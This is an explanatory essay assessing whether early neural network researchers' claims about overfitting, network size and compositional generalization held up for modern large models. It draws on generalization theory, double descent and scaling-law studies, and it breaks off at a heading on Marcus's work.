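# Which predictions by early neural network researchers about reliability held up at scale

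## The early claims and what counts as a fair test of them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers built simple ones in the 1950s, and interest revived in the mid-1980s, when a practical method for training larger ones became widely known. Between 1980 and 1999, both the people who built networks and the people who doubted them published claims about how such systems would fail. Some wrote that a network too large for its data would generalize badly, meaning it would do poorly on cases outside its training data. Others wrote that networks would answer confidently where they had no evidence, that nobody would be able to explain what a trained network had learned, or that networks would rely on accidental cues. These early researchers usually worked with systems that had thousands of adjustable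 numbers. The largest systems now have trillions and still learn by the same basic procedure, so researchers can test the old claims on networks that nobody could have built at the time.

### How a network learns

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes neural networks in terms that still apply ("connectionism" was the period's name for the neural network approach to the mind). A network consists of units, each with a number called its activation, and connections between them, each with a strength called its weight. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. A unit typically adds up the influences it receives and applies a simple formula f to the total, so its activation is f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …). The user sets the activations of the input units, activation spreads through the network, and the activations of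 the output units encode the answer. Units in between are called hidden units, and a row of them is a hidden layer. Training determines what the hidden units stand for, without anyone specifying it.

Training changes a network's weights. For each example, the training program computes the error between the network's output and the right answer, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error: new weight = old weight − step size × the rate at which the error rises with that weight. In *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, LeCun, Bengio and colleagues described learning in general this way, as the search for a minimum of an "objective function", a single number that measures performance.

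Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), a profile of the psychologist James McClelland, recounts that hidden layers were once hard to train because earlier methods corrected only the final layer. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in *Nature* in 1986, sends the error signal backward through the network so that every weight receives its share of the correction. McClelland illustrates the method's weakness with a model that predicts "sugar" when the sentence is "John likes coffee with cream and honey". The correction may make the model less likely to predict "sugar" for everybody, although the sentence was only about John, and it takes many more sentences to undo that change.

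Language models go through further stages of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the sequence for six models. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in web pages, code and scientific papers. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. A shorter stage does the same with more carefully chosen material. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated customer, and a checking program scores the outcome. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations of good answers. Only fine-tuning closely resembles what most early researchers did, which was to show a network inputs together with the outputs they wanted.

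### From thousands of weights to trillions

ALVINN, a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates how small early networks could be. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the 1990 version. It had 960 input units, one for each pixel of a 30 by 32 camera image, connected to 5 hidden units. Those connected to 30 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right, for a total of 4,950 connections (960 × 5 + 5 × 30). The network learned to imitate a person who drove the van for about five minutes, during which it received roughly fifty camera images. Software shifted and rotated each image to make fourteen more, and a buffer held 200 of these patterns at a time. After training, the network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

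Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), has 2.8 trillion weights, about 566 million times as many as ALVINN had connections. It uses only some of them at a time. *Kimi K3* (2026), which describes the model Moonshot derived Kimi-K3.1-Pro from, reports that 104 billion of that model's weights are active at a time.

Scale includes the number of weights, the amount of training data, and the computation spent on training, and these need not grow in step. ALVINN had about 25 weights for every pattern in its buffer. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has about 379 billion weights and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 40 tokens per weight. A token and a road image are different units, but judging whether a network is too big for its data requires both the number of weights and the amount of data.

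### Builders and critics

The best-known builders of neural networks in the 1980s were psychologists. Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton led the Parallel Distributed Processing group, named after the two volumes it published in 1986. They wanted to model human perception and memory; McClelland told Stanford HAI, "I was never thinking about building an AI." Hinton brought the group the idea of distributed representation, in which a word or concept is represented only by the combined activity of many units.

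Bell Labs aimed to build a working product. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* traces the laboratory's work on handwritten digits from postal ZIP codes in the mid-1980s to commercial check-reading machines in 1996. Yann LeCun, who joined in 1988, led much of this work. At one point the system read more than a tenth of the checks deposited in the United States, according to a book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The work went badly on larger and more complex images.

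A third group of builders were theorists. The Bayesians among them, such as David MacKay and Radford Neal, wanted to replace the single best setting of the weights with a probability distribution over all settings that fit the data. This is hard because, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019), the distribution generally has too many separate peaks to visit them all, so practitioners approximate it and judge the result by how well it predicts. Physicists borrowed the mathematics of large collections of particles to calculate how error on new cases falls as examples accumulate. The groups overlapped. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), which compared digit readers, appeared in a volume on statistical mechanics, and Vladimir Vapnik, a leading theorist of learning from limited data, was a co-author.

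The critics came mostly from cognitive science and from symbolic AI, the tradition that treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn belonged to the first group, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert to the second. Minsky and Papert doubted that results on small networks would carry over to large ones. Smolensky reported that many critics would grant that networks were useful for low-level work such as early vision, but for little above it. Some of the most careful doubts in print also came from people who built networks, including Smolensky.

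### What makes a claim testable

An early claim is testable here if it appeared in print before 2000, concerns a failure or a safeguard against one, and is specific enough for a result on a large model to contradict it. The third condition excludes the most claims, because many remarks from the period are too vague to be right or wrong. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), a study of 18 sizes of image network, gives an example of a hypothesis that fully meets this condition. It proposes that smaller networks fail on different inputs, not just on more of them, and treats this as unsupported if the sets of errors at different sizes overlap by more than 0.90 in every comparison. Hardly any early researcher wrote down such a threshold, so someone has to set one later, and should do so before looking at the modern evidence.

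Claims also differ in what could count against them. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a network with a single layer of weights can recognize only a limited range of patterns. Because this is a theorem, no large model can refute it, and the only thing to check is whether it applies to a given network. It does not apply to networks with hidden layers, which have more than one layer of weights.

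The advice to collect several training examples for every weight is a rule of thumb with exceptions, so one counterexample is only weak evidence against it. A whole generation of systems that worked well without following it would be strong evidence.

Pomerleau reported that he had trained ALVINN on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, and that the van swerved from side to side when it drove back with the ditch on the left. The network had learned to steer largely by the ditch. Later results can't change what happened with that network on that road, but they can test Pomerleau's generalization that ALVINN networks tend to rely on any image feature that consistently goes with the correct steering.

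An expectation about the future is the loosest kind of claim. Smolensky wrote that it was "far from clear" whether networks had enough computational power for high-level cognitive tasks, and that "serious obstacles" stood in the way. A statement this guarded is hard to contradict, but it still implies that networks would not succeed at these tasks until those obstacles were overcome.

The ditch example also illustrates the four possible verdicts, without assuming which is right. The claim fell away if reliance on such landmarks shrank as networks and their training data grew, until it hardly mattered in use. It persisted if large driving networks still swerve when a landmark changes sides. It changed form if the swerving stopped but the same reliance on a convenient correlation appeared elsewhere, such as in a model that grades essays by their length. It is undecided if the evidence conflicts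 or nobody has made the right comparison. Almost any new failure resembles an old one if the description is vague enough, so "changed form" is a fair verdict only if the early researcher's explanation for the original failure also explains the new one.

### Why one failure today proves little

A fair test of an early warning measures the same failure in the same way at several network sizes, to see how it changes as networks grow. A single mistake by a large model can't establish that change, even if it matches the warning, and such examples are easy to find.

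*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) made such a measurement on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. It recorded how soon each model first failed to recognize a duplicate in a task lasting hundreds of steps. The rate of first failures was 28 times higher in the model with 8 billion weights than in the one with 32 billion. The difference between the 14-billion and 32-billion models was too small to establish statistically. Someone who tested only the 8-billion model would have reported a serious defect of language models that a test of only the largest might have missed.

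Scale can also make a reliability problem worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested how well Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion weights forecast simulated epidemics that end in a crash, before and after the later stages of training. Later training made the forecasts worse, especially for the larger model. It increased errors at least tenfold on 41% of the crash series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Neither model showed such an increase on a control set of straight-line series.

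The design of that second study matters as much as its result, because size seldom changes alone. *Kimi K3* differs from its predecessor Kimi K2 in architecture, data and training recipe as well as in size. Models of the same size can also behave very differently. *K2-Horizon* compares open-weight models of about 30 to 39 billion weights on a benchmark that measures how often a model that lacks the right answer holds back instead of giving a wrong one. Their scores range from 15 to 87 out of 100. Later training can also greatly change a model without changing its size. The largest K2-Horizon model passed 37.8% of a set of command-line tasks at the end of mid-training and 70.2% on release. Kimi likewise describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training computation. If we only compared a small old model with a large new one, we would attribute all such gains to size.

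Researchers can get around this by using models that share training data. *K2-Horizon* includes four models pretrained on the same text. The Pythia models share both their data and their training procedure, which is why *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) used them, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion weights. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used the Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and were fine-tuned on the same data. It examined habits the models had picked up from quirks in those data, such as dropping the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". All three sizes learned the habits, and the smallest did so most consistently, but there was no other obvious pattern by size.

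Even a clean comparison within one model family may not generalize to other families. *CritICL* (2026) suggests that failures shared by a family's large and small models may come from their common architecture, training data, and tokenization. This is a hypothesis, but it means that "persisted" is a safer verdict when several families show the same failure. The models in the controlled families are also much smaller than the largest models, which almost nobody outside the companies that make them can afford to train twice.

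### The danger of choosing claims that came true

The most serious threat to a fair test is choosing the predictions selectively. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s wrote thousands of pages, and a warning that now looks shrewd gets quoted while the claims around it are ignored. Anyone who scores the passage about the ditch in Pomerleau's paper should also score the advice directly after it on the same page, that training several specialized networks, one for one-lane roads and another for two-lane roads, is more efficient than training one network for everything. Today's general-purpose models seem to go against that advice, although the K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model for five domains before merging them.

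Smolensky's expectations are easier to test fairly than most because he numbered them. He listed five doubts and six hopes, and graded them from "far from clear" through "a reasonable chance" to "very likely". Quoting only the doubts or only the hopes would misrepresent him as a pessimist or an enthusiast. He also limited one of his doubts to networks "in something like their present forms", so it would be unfair to test that doubt against networks of another form.

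Hindsight also distorts explanations. *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a recorded course lecture, argues that the popular account of why researchers abandoned the method in the 1990s was largely wrong, and that the real causes were slow computers and small data sets. If so, an early researcher could observe a failure accurately and still misjudge whether it was inherent to neural networks or due to the computers of 1995. The lecture ends with a written bet from that year between two machine learning researchers about what would happen next. Bets are useful evidence because both parties must settle the terms before either knows the outcome. Most claims from the period had no terms agreed in advance, and the best substitute is to consider each claim in its author's own wording, together with the author's argument for it and accompanying predictions.

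## The claim that a network must be small for its data

Overfitting occurs when a model fits chance features of its training examples, so that its error on those examples keeps falling while its error on new cases rises. *Lessons in Neural Network Training* (Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi, 1997) illustrates this by fitting polynomials to 21 noisy points from a sine wave. A polynomial of order 10 followed the wave reasonably well. One of order 20, which has as many coefficients as there were points, matched the points very closely but strayed far from the wave between them. Many early researchers expected neural networks to behave the same way, since every added weight gives a network more freedom to fit noise. They concluded that a network has to be small for its data, and some tried to work out how small.

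### What Baum and Haussler proved

Baum and Haussler (1989) gave the most precise answer in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*. They considered networks that answer yes or no. Such a network shatters a set of m inputs if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them yes or no, some setting of its weights produces that labeling. Baum and Haussler measured what a network can represent by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs the network can shatter.

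The simplest case is a single unit with two inputs and a threshold, which divides a plane with a straight line. It can shatter three points that form a triangle, since a line can separate any one of them from the other two. It can't shatter four points. If they are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The unit's VC dimension is therefore three, which is also its number of weights if the threshold counts as a weight. This matters for overfitting because a network that can reproduce any labels on its training set will fit them whether or not they contain a pattern, so a good fit is no evidence that it has learned anything.

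Baum and Haussler assumed that training examples and future cases come independently from the same distribution, which could be any distribution. Their theorem does not cover failures on cases from a different one. They wanted a guarantee for any learning algorithm, not only backpropagation. They measured capacity by everything the architecture could represent under some setting of its weights, and showed that this capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, W.

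Their proof is a counting argument. A network with N units and W weights can label m inputs in at most (eNm/W)^W different ways, where e is about 2.718. For large m this is a tiny fraction of the 2^m conceivable labelings. A weight setting with a high error rate on new cases would have to be very lucky to fit a large random sample, and there are too few distinct labelings for any of the bad settings to be likely to have that much luck. So with enough examples, any setting that fits them well is almost certainly a good one. "Enough" means

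m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε),

where ε is the error rate the user will tolerate on new cases and ln is the natural logarithm. If the network gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of that many examples right, it will almost certainly get at least 1 − ε of future cases right.

For a network with 1,000 weights and 50 units, and a target of 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1), 32W/ε is 320,000 and ln(32N/ε) is about 9.7, so the formula requires about 3.1 million examples. Baum and Haussler thought this far too high. They called the constant 32 "undoubtably an overestimate" and suspected that the logarithm was unnecessary too. Dropping both leaves W/ε, which is 10,000 examples for this network, or ten per weight. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested the same rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler wrote that it "appears to work fairly well in practice".

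They also proved a result in the other direction. For networks with one hidden layer, any algorithm that uses fewer than roughly W/ε examples will sometimes fail on some distributions. A shortage of examples therefore makes failure possible on an unfavorable problem, but it doesn't make failure likely on handwritten digits. Like Minsky and Papert's theorem, these results are proven, so experiments could refute only the rule of thumb and the belief that came with it, that a network with more weights than examples would generalize badly.

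### Experiments that went against the rule

People building networks at the time were breaking the rule. ALVINN had 4,950 connections, so the rule called for about 49,500 examples, but its buffer held 200. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000) credit Martin and Pittman with the first published doubt they knew of. Martin and Pittman trained networks to read hand-printed characters, and in 1991 they reported "only marginal and inconsistent indications that constraining net capacity improves generalization".

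Lawrence, Tsoi and Giles (1996), in *Local minima and generalization*, listed as a popular belief the rule that a network should have fewer weights than data points, and reported that the best number of weights could be much larger. In their follow-up, *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, they gave a "teacher" network with 10 hidden units random weights and recorded its outputs, then trained "student" networks with 10 to 50 hidden units to imitate it. With 200 training examples, every student had more weights than examples (from 221 to 1,101). The students that did best on new cases had 30 hidden units on average, although 10 would have been enough to copy the teacher exactly. With 2,000 or 20,000 examples, the best had 40.

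They attributed the larger networks' advantage to imperfect training. Backpropagation never found the exact solution in the small students, and extra units made it easier to find a good one. This is a limited defense of large networks, because they expected the advantage to disappear if someone could train the small network perfectly. With 2,000 examples, the advantage was already smaller when they compared the best runs instead of the average ones.

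Their test on real data was more extreme. They trained networks with between 7,810 and 18,210 weights to recognize ten people from five photographs each, 50 examples in all. The largest network, with 364 weights per example, generalized best. But Lawrence and colleagues also showed that networks with as few as three hidden units could overfit badly when the sine-wave data was cut from 21 points to 6.

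Caruana and colleagues tested networks on seven problems, including the pronunciation of English text, the control of a robot arm and Pomerleau's road images. They used 100 to 1,000 training examples and networks with up to 800 hidden units, or about 100,000 weights. Very large networks did worse than medium-sized ones on only three of the problems, including the road images, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to detect. Making a network slightly too small did more harm than making it far too large.

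To find out why, they compared an 800-unit network at each stage of training with the best smaller networks. It first resembled the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one, and so on. Backpropagation starts with small weights and needs many steps to make them large, and a network with small weights can only compute fairly smooth functions. A large network therefore passes through simple solutions before complicated ones. Early stopping, which means ending training when error on a separate set of examples stops falling, gives roughly the network that a smaller architecture would have produced. The result depended on the algorithm, since conjugate gradient, a faster training method, overfitted more on a test problem and was more sensitive to the network's size.

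Peter Bartlett supplied a theory that fits these observations. As Caruana and colleagues summarize his 1997 result, the number of examples a classifier needs grows as A^(2l), ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is a limit on the total magnitude of the weights and l is the number of layers. With two layers, doubling A multiplies the required examples by 16. The number of weights does not affect the requirement, so adding units does not call for more examples as long as the total magnitude stays within A.

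### Double descent

Physicists had meanwhile found a case in which the old warning held only over a certain range. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) credits Vallet and colleagues with demonstrating it in 1989 on artificial data. Vallet's group used a linear classifier that takes the smallest weights when several settings fit the data equally well. Its error on new cases peaked when the number of examples equaled the number of weights. Opper and colleagues proved a version of this in 1990. Plotted against model size, error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, which is why researchers now call the pattern double descent.

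A small example shows where the peak comes from. Two noisy points lie close together, and a model with two weights, a slope and an intercept, has to pass through both. Only one line does, and the noise may make it far too steep. Adding a third weight, which lets the line curve, gives infinitely many solutions that pass through the points. The steep line is still one of them, with the third weight at zero, so the solution with the smallest weights overall can be no larger than before and is usually smaller. Each further weight adds more solutions to choose from. Anyone who stopped enlarging a model at the peak would have seen results that fit the old warning.

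This work had little influence on machine learning until 2019, when Belkin and colleagues rediscovered the pattern, named it, and found it in two-layer networks and in models built from decision trees. Nakkiran and colleagues then found it in deep networks. Stephenson and Lee (2021) report in *When and how epochwise double descent happens* that early stopping removed the peak in those experiments. They studied a related pattern, in which error falls, rises and falls again as training continues, in an image classifier trained with up to 10% of its labels replaced at random. This pattern appeared only in the wider networks, and only when more than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong. At noise levels moderately above that threshold, error fell lower the second time than the first, so stopping early gave a worse network than continuing to train. At still higher levels, the second fall did not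 go lower than the first, so stopping early was better.

### Which premise failed

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment that did most to discredit weight counting. They replaced the labels of training images with random ones and found that standard image networks could learn those too. The same kinds of network generalized well when trained on the true labels. Because the architecture, the number of weights and the number of images are the same in both cases, no measure that depends only on these can explain why a network generalizes from the true labels but not from random ones, which contain no pattern to generalize.

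Zhang and colleagues concluded that the field had to rethink generalization, and repeated the point in 2021. Wilson disagrees in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), and argues that mathematics from before the deep learning boom already explains their result. Wilson reproduces it with a polynomial of order 150 instead of a neural network, using a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The penalty makes the model prefer simple solutions without excluding any others in advance, so it fits simple data with a simple curve and uses its high-order terms only when nothing else will fit, as with pure noise.

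One of these older results bounds error by how far the trained network can be compressed:

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here C is the number of bits needed to store the trained network, n is the number of independent examples, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If a network compresses to 10,000 bits and was trained on 50,000 examples, the last term is about 0.26 at 95% confidence, whether the network has a thousand weights or ten million. Wilson cites a tighter version from 2022, which guarantees that a network with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

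Like Baum and Haussler's, this formula holds for any distribution and for any method of finding the network. But it measures the complexity of the one solution that training found, while the VC dimension depends on every solution the architecture could have represented. The weak premise in the older reasoning was therefore its measure of capacity. The assumption of an arbitrary distribution was a less important problem, although it explains why the proof that some distributions can't be learned from a small sample had so little practical effect. Real images have regularities, and a network that has learned them compresses well. A network that has memorized random labels doesn't, so the formula correctly gives no guarantee for it. Baum and Haussler came close to this view when they showed that if training sets most weights to zero, the number of examples required depends mainly on the weights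 that remain.

Researchers still disagree about how much the training algorithm contributes to generalization. Caruana and colleagues thought backpropagation's gradual path was essential. Wilson points to a 2022 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a network fit the training data, and got networks that generalized competitively. This suggests that most weight settings that fit real data generalize well, and that backpropagation's bias toward smooth solutions helps but isn't necessary. Wilson also reports that larger networks compress to smaller files after training than small ones do, and considers the reason an open question.

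The rule of thumb that a network needs ten training examples per weight did not hold up. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million weights and is usually trained on about 1.3 million photographs, which is about 19 weights per example. Large networks made such cases normal, but scale did not overturn the rule, since a face recognizer with 50 training images had already contradicted it.

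### Whether language models follow the old ratio

Language models look like an exception, because they have far more training tokens than weights. *EfficientLLM* (2025) recounts how this came about. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens, roughly one per weight. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight became a common guideline. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run now go up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

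These ratios satisfy Widrow's rule, but the developers chose them for another reason. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the error of language models with the formula

L = E + A/W^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss (the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that actually comes next), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the part of text that nobody could predict. For a fixed amount of text, a larger W only ever lowers the predicted loss, so the formula contains no overfitting at all. By this account Gopher's size did no harm in itself, and its developers would simply have gained more by spending the computation on additional text. A model that reads its data once also has little opportunity to overfit. Every passage is new when the model first predicts it, so its training loss is close to a test on unseen cases.

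Baum and Haussler's theorem also requires independent examples, and tokens are not independent. After "the United", the token "States" adds little information, and an article about one chess match repeats the same two names throughout. A model usually learns less from a thousand tokens of one document than from a thousand tokens drawn from a thousand documents. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts whole documents as the independent examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. By that count they violate the rule more than ResNet-50 does, so their success at 20 tokens per weight is poor evidence for it.

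### Guarantees for language models

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing, and bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous for language models. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues used the compression formula to give the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. To make the networks compressible enough, they restricted training to a small number of adjustable directions, so that a random seed and a short list of numbers specified the whole network. This restriction made the networks' output much worse, and those with the best guarantees wrote ungrammatical text.

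*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) found a way to use tokens by applying the mathematics of martingales, which deals with sequences in which each step depends on the ones before. Because tokens far outnumber documents, the networks no longer needed such drastic compression, and rounding each weight to two bits was enough. For Meta's LLaMA2 with 7 billion weights, the paper guarantees that the model's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The guarantee for the version with 70 billion weights was weaker, at 58.3%, because its file is larger and the amount of text was the same.

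These guarantees cover newly drawn next tokens, but only for contexts in the data used to compute them. They also apply to the rounded model, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects that they may not hold for the original LLaMA2, the model of interest.

Another experiment in the 2024 paper supports the connection between compression and generalization more directly. Lotfi and colleagues trained small language models on two kinds of number sequence, one generated by short formulas and one random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences far sooner than the ones generated by formulas.

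Finzi and colleagues studied what happens when data grow along with the model, at 20 tokens per weight. The main quantity in their bound for the loss on new text is approximately (W/D) × b × ln 2, where W/D is the old ratio of weights to data and b is the number of bits per weight after rounding. It estimates how much information the network could hold per token. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2 and the bound puts the loss on new text at most 1.8 higher, while random guessing gives a loss of about 11. On the Pythia models, the bound improved with size even though W/D stayed constant, because the larger models' losses varied less from token to token and rounding damaged them less.

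They also estimated how much information a model had absorbed from how fast its loss fell during training. The estimate grew as about the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large had absorbed about twice as much. For the Pythia models, this estimate gives weaker guarantees than counting weights does, but by extrapolation it would give stronger ones starting somewhere above 20 billion weights.

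The most recent guarantees cover reinforcement learning, where a very large model may learn from relatively few problems. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model normally, then trained a second copy to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, in the extreme case just one. The second copy's changes from the original model therefore fit in a very small file. These copies kept 84–97% of the first model's performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Their guaranteed accuracy on new problems of the same kind was within 6–11% of their measured accuracy.

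### Overfitting on repeated text

Developers may not be able to keep training on each text only once. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. To see what happens when text runs out, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Overfitting returned, and a model with 300 million weights got worse on new text after too many passes. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes for each size.

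This looks like the failure that early researchers warned of, but Kim and colleagues remedied it with stronger weight decay rather than a smaller network. Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and they found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, loss fell steadily with size up to 1.4 billion weights, or seven per token. This is consistent with Bartlett's theory, which limits the size of the weights but not their number. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks, which roughly resembles the Bayesian averaging that MacKay and Neal favored, worked even better. Three averaged models of 300 million weights each had a lower loss than the best that the researchers projected for a single model of any size.

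Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the damage across hundreds of models with up to a billion weights. They added one term to Hoffmann's formula:

penalty = P × R × (W/U),

where R is the number of passes after the first, U is the number of distinct tokens, and P is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A model with a billion weights that makes four extra passes over 500 million tokens incurs a penalty of 8P (4 × 2). Halving the weights halves the penalty, and so does halving the extra passes. With a single pass the penalty is zero, however many weights the model has. More detailed versions of the formula fit better and have the penalty rising faster than in proportion to both factors. Strong weight decay reduced P by about 70%.

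The early worry about too many weights per example still applies when data is repeated, and Baum and Haussler's explanation still holds in outline. A network with more weights can fit more accidental patterns, given enough passes over the data. But their advice to keep the network small for its data does not follow. Lovelace and colleagues compared two models, each trained on 500 million distinct tokens with the same computing budget. Hoffmann's formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave 700 million weights and ten passes. Lovelace and colleagues' own formula gave 2.2 billion weights and three passes. The larger model predicted new text better, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) of 17.7 against 20.4.

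The best number of passes over the data also depends on training details that nobody had optimized for repeated text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on a billion tokens and varied the batch size, the number of text sequences the program averages over before each change to the weights. Smaller batches than usual made each step noisier, which seems to have discouraged overfitting. Tuning the batch size raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 40 to 112 for one with 153 million. Cutting the text into new sequences on every pass and applying weight decay to the part of the model that represents individual tokens raised these numbers further, to 32 and 240. The larger model always reached its best number of passes sooner, but it also performed better at that point. With tuned batches, its loss on new text was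 2.98, compared with 3.09 for a model with 474 million weights and 3.33 for the smallest.

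## The claim that networks cannot handle new combinations

Baum and Haussler's theorem covers only new cases of the kind a network has trained on, such as a seven in unfamiliar handwriting. Critics in the 1980s and 1990s were more interested in two harder kinds of generalization. In recombination, every part is familiar but the arrangement is new, as when someone who has only read "John loves the girl" reads "the girl loves John". In extension, a rule has to hold outside the range of the examples, as when a child who practiced addition on three-digit numbers adds ten-digit ones. The critics argued that success with similar cases was no reason to expect success at either.

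### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, started from an observation about people. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity: the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others made of the same parts. A tourist with a phrase book lacks it. The tourist can learn the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. Their argument had three premises:

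1. Thought is systematic, in people and probably in animals too.
2. The explanation is that thoughts have parts. The two thoughts about John and the girl contain the same symbols in different positions, and mental processes respond to how the symbols are arranged.
3. A network has symbols of this kind only if it implements a symbol system, in the way that a computer's circuits implement a program.

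They concluded that neural networks are either the wrong theory of the mind or a theory of its hardware.

The third premise is the contested one. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one unit might stand for "P and Q and R" and another for "P and Q". The labels look related to a human reader, but the network doesn't use them, so its connections could let it infer P from the first unit and not from the second. On this view, they wrote, gaps in ability "should proliferate arbitrarily". For example, a network might make such inferences only from premises it had acquired on Tuesdays. They granted that a builder could give every network that represents "a is larger than b" a matching unit for "b is larger than a". But they wanted a mechanism that would reliably produce systematic networks, and the only one they knew of was a symbol system.

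Fodor and Pylyshyn's second argument was that networks could not have an expandable memory. People can follow longer sentences and do longer sums with pencil and paper, which suggests that their knowledge covers far more cases than their memory can hold at once. Adding memory to a conventional computer likewise leaves its program unchanged. In a network, the connections are the program, so adding units changes the program too.

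Their main subject was the human mind, so a machine that behaves systematically wouldn't by itself prove them wrong. But the prediction about gaps concerns what networks do when nobody has built symbols into them, so the behavior of large models can contradict it.

### Smolensky's reply

Smolensky rejected the third premise by showing how a network could represent structure without a unit for each symbol. His *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* described the tensor product, a method for attaching a value to a variable, such as "John" to "the one who loves".

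For example, the activations (1, 2) could stand for John and (3, 1) for the girl, with (1, 1) for the role of lover and (1, −1) for the role of loved one. Multiplying each of John's numbers by each of the lover role's numbers gives (1, 1, 2, 2), which represents John as the lover. The girl as loved one is (3, −3, 1, −1). Adding these gives (4, −2, 3, 1), the pattern for "John loves the girl" across four units. The same steps for "the girl loves John" give (4, 2, 3, −1).

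The network can recover the parts. It finds the lover in the first pattern by multiplying each pair of activations by (1, 1) and adding, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Half of (2, 4) is (1, 2), which is John. The same operation on the second pattern gives (3, 1), the girl. One fixed procedure can therefore find the lover in either sentence, although the same parts have different roles in each and no single unit stands for John or for the lover.

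This shows that a network can represent structured thoughts, but not that it would learn to, because a person chose the roles and the multiplication in this example. Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism was therefore still unmet.

Smolensky also doubted that the parts of a thought keep exactly the same meaning in every context. A network that derived its representation of coffee from "can with coffee" would get a different one from "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" changed its meaning between the premises, the conclusion would not follow. Smolensky expected networks to follow such rules approximately, because they balance many soft constraints instead of applying a rule. Their ability would look like rule-following from outside, but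 their performance would "typically deviate" from the rule. This prediction differs from both arbitrary gaps in ability and the flawless rule-following of a symbol system.

### Why Marcus's network could not copy odd numbers

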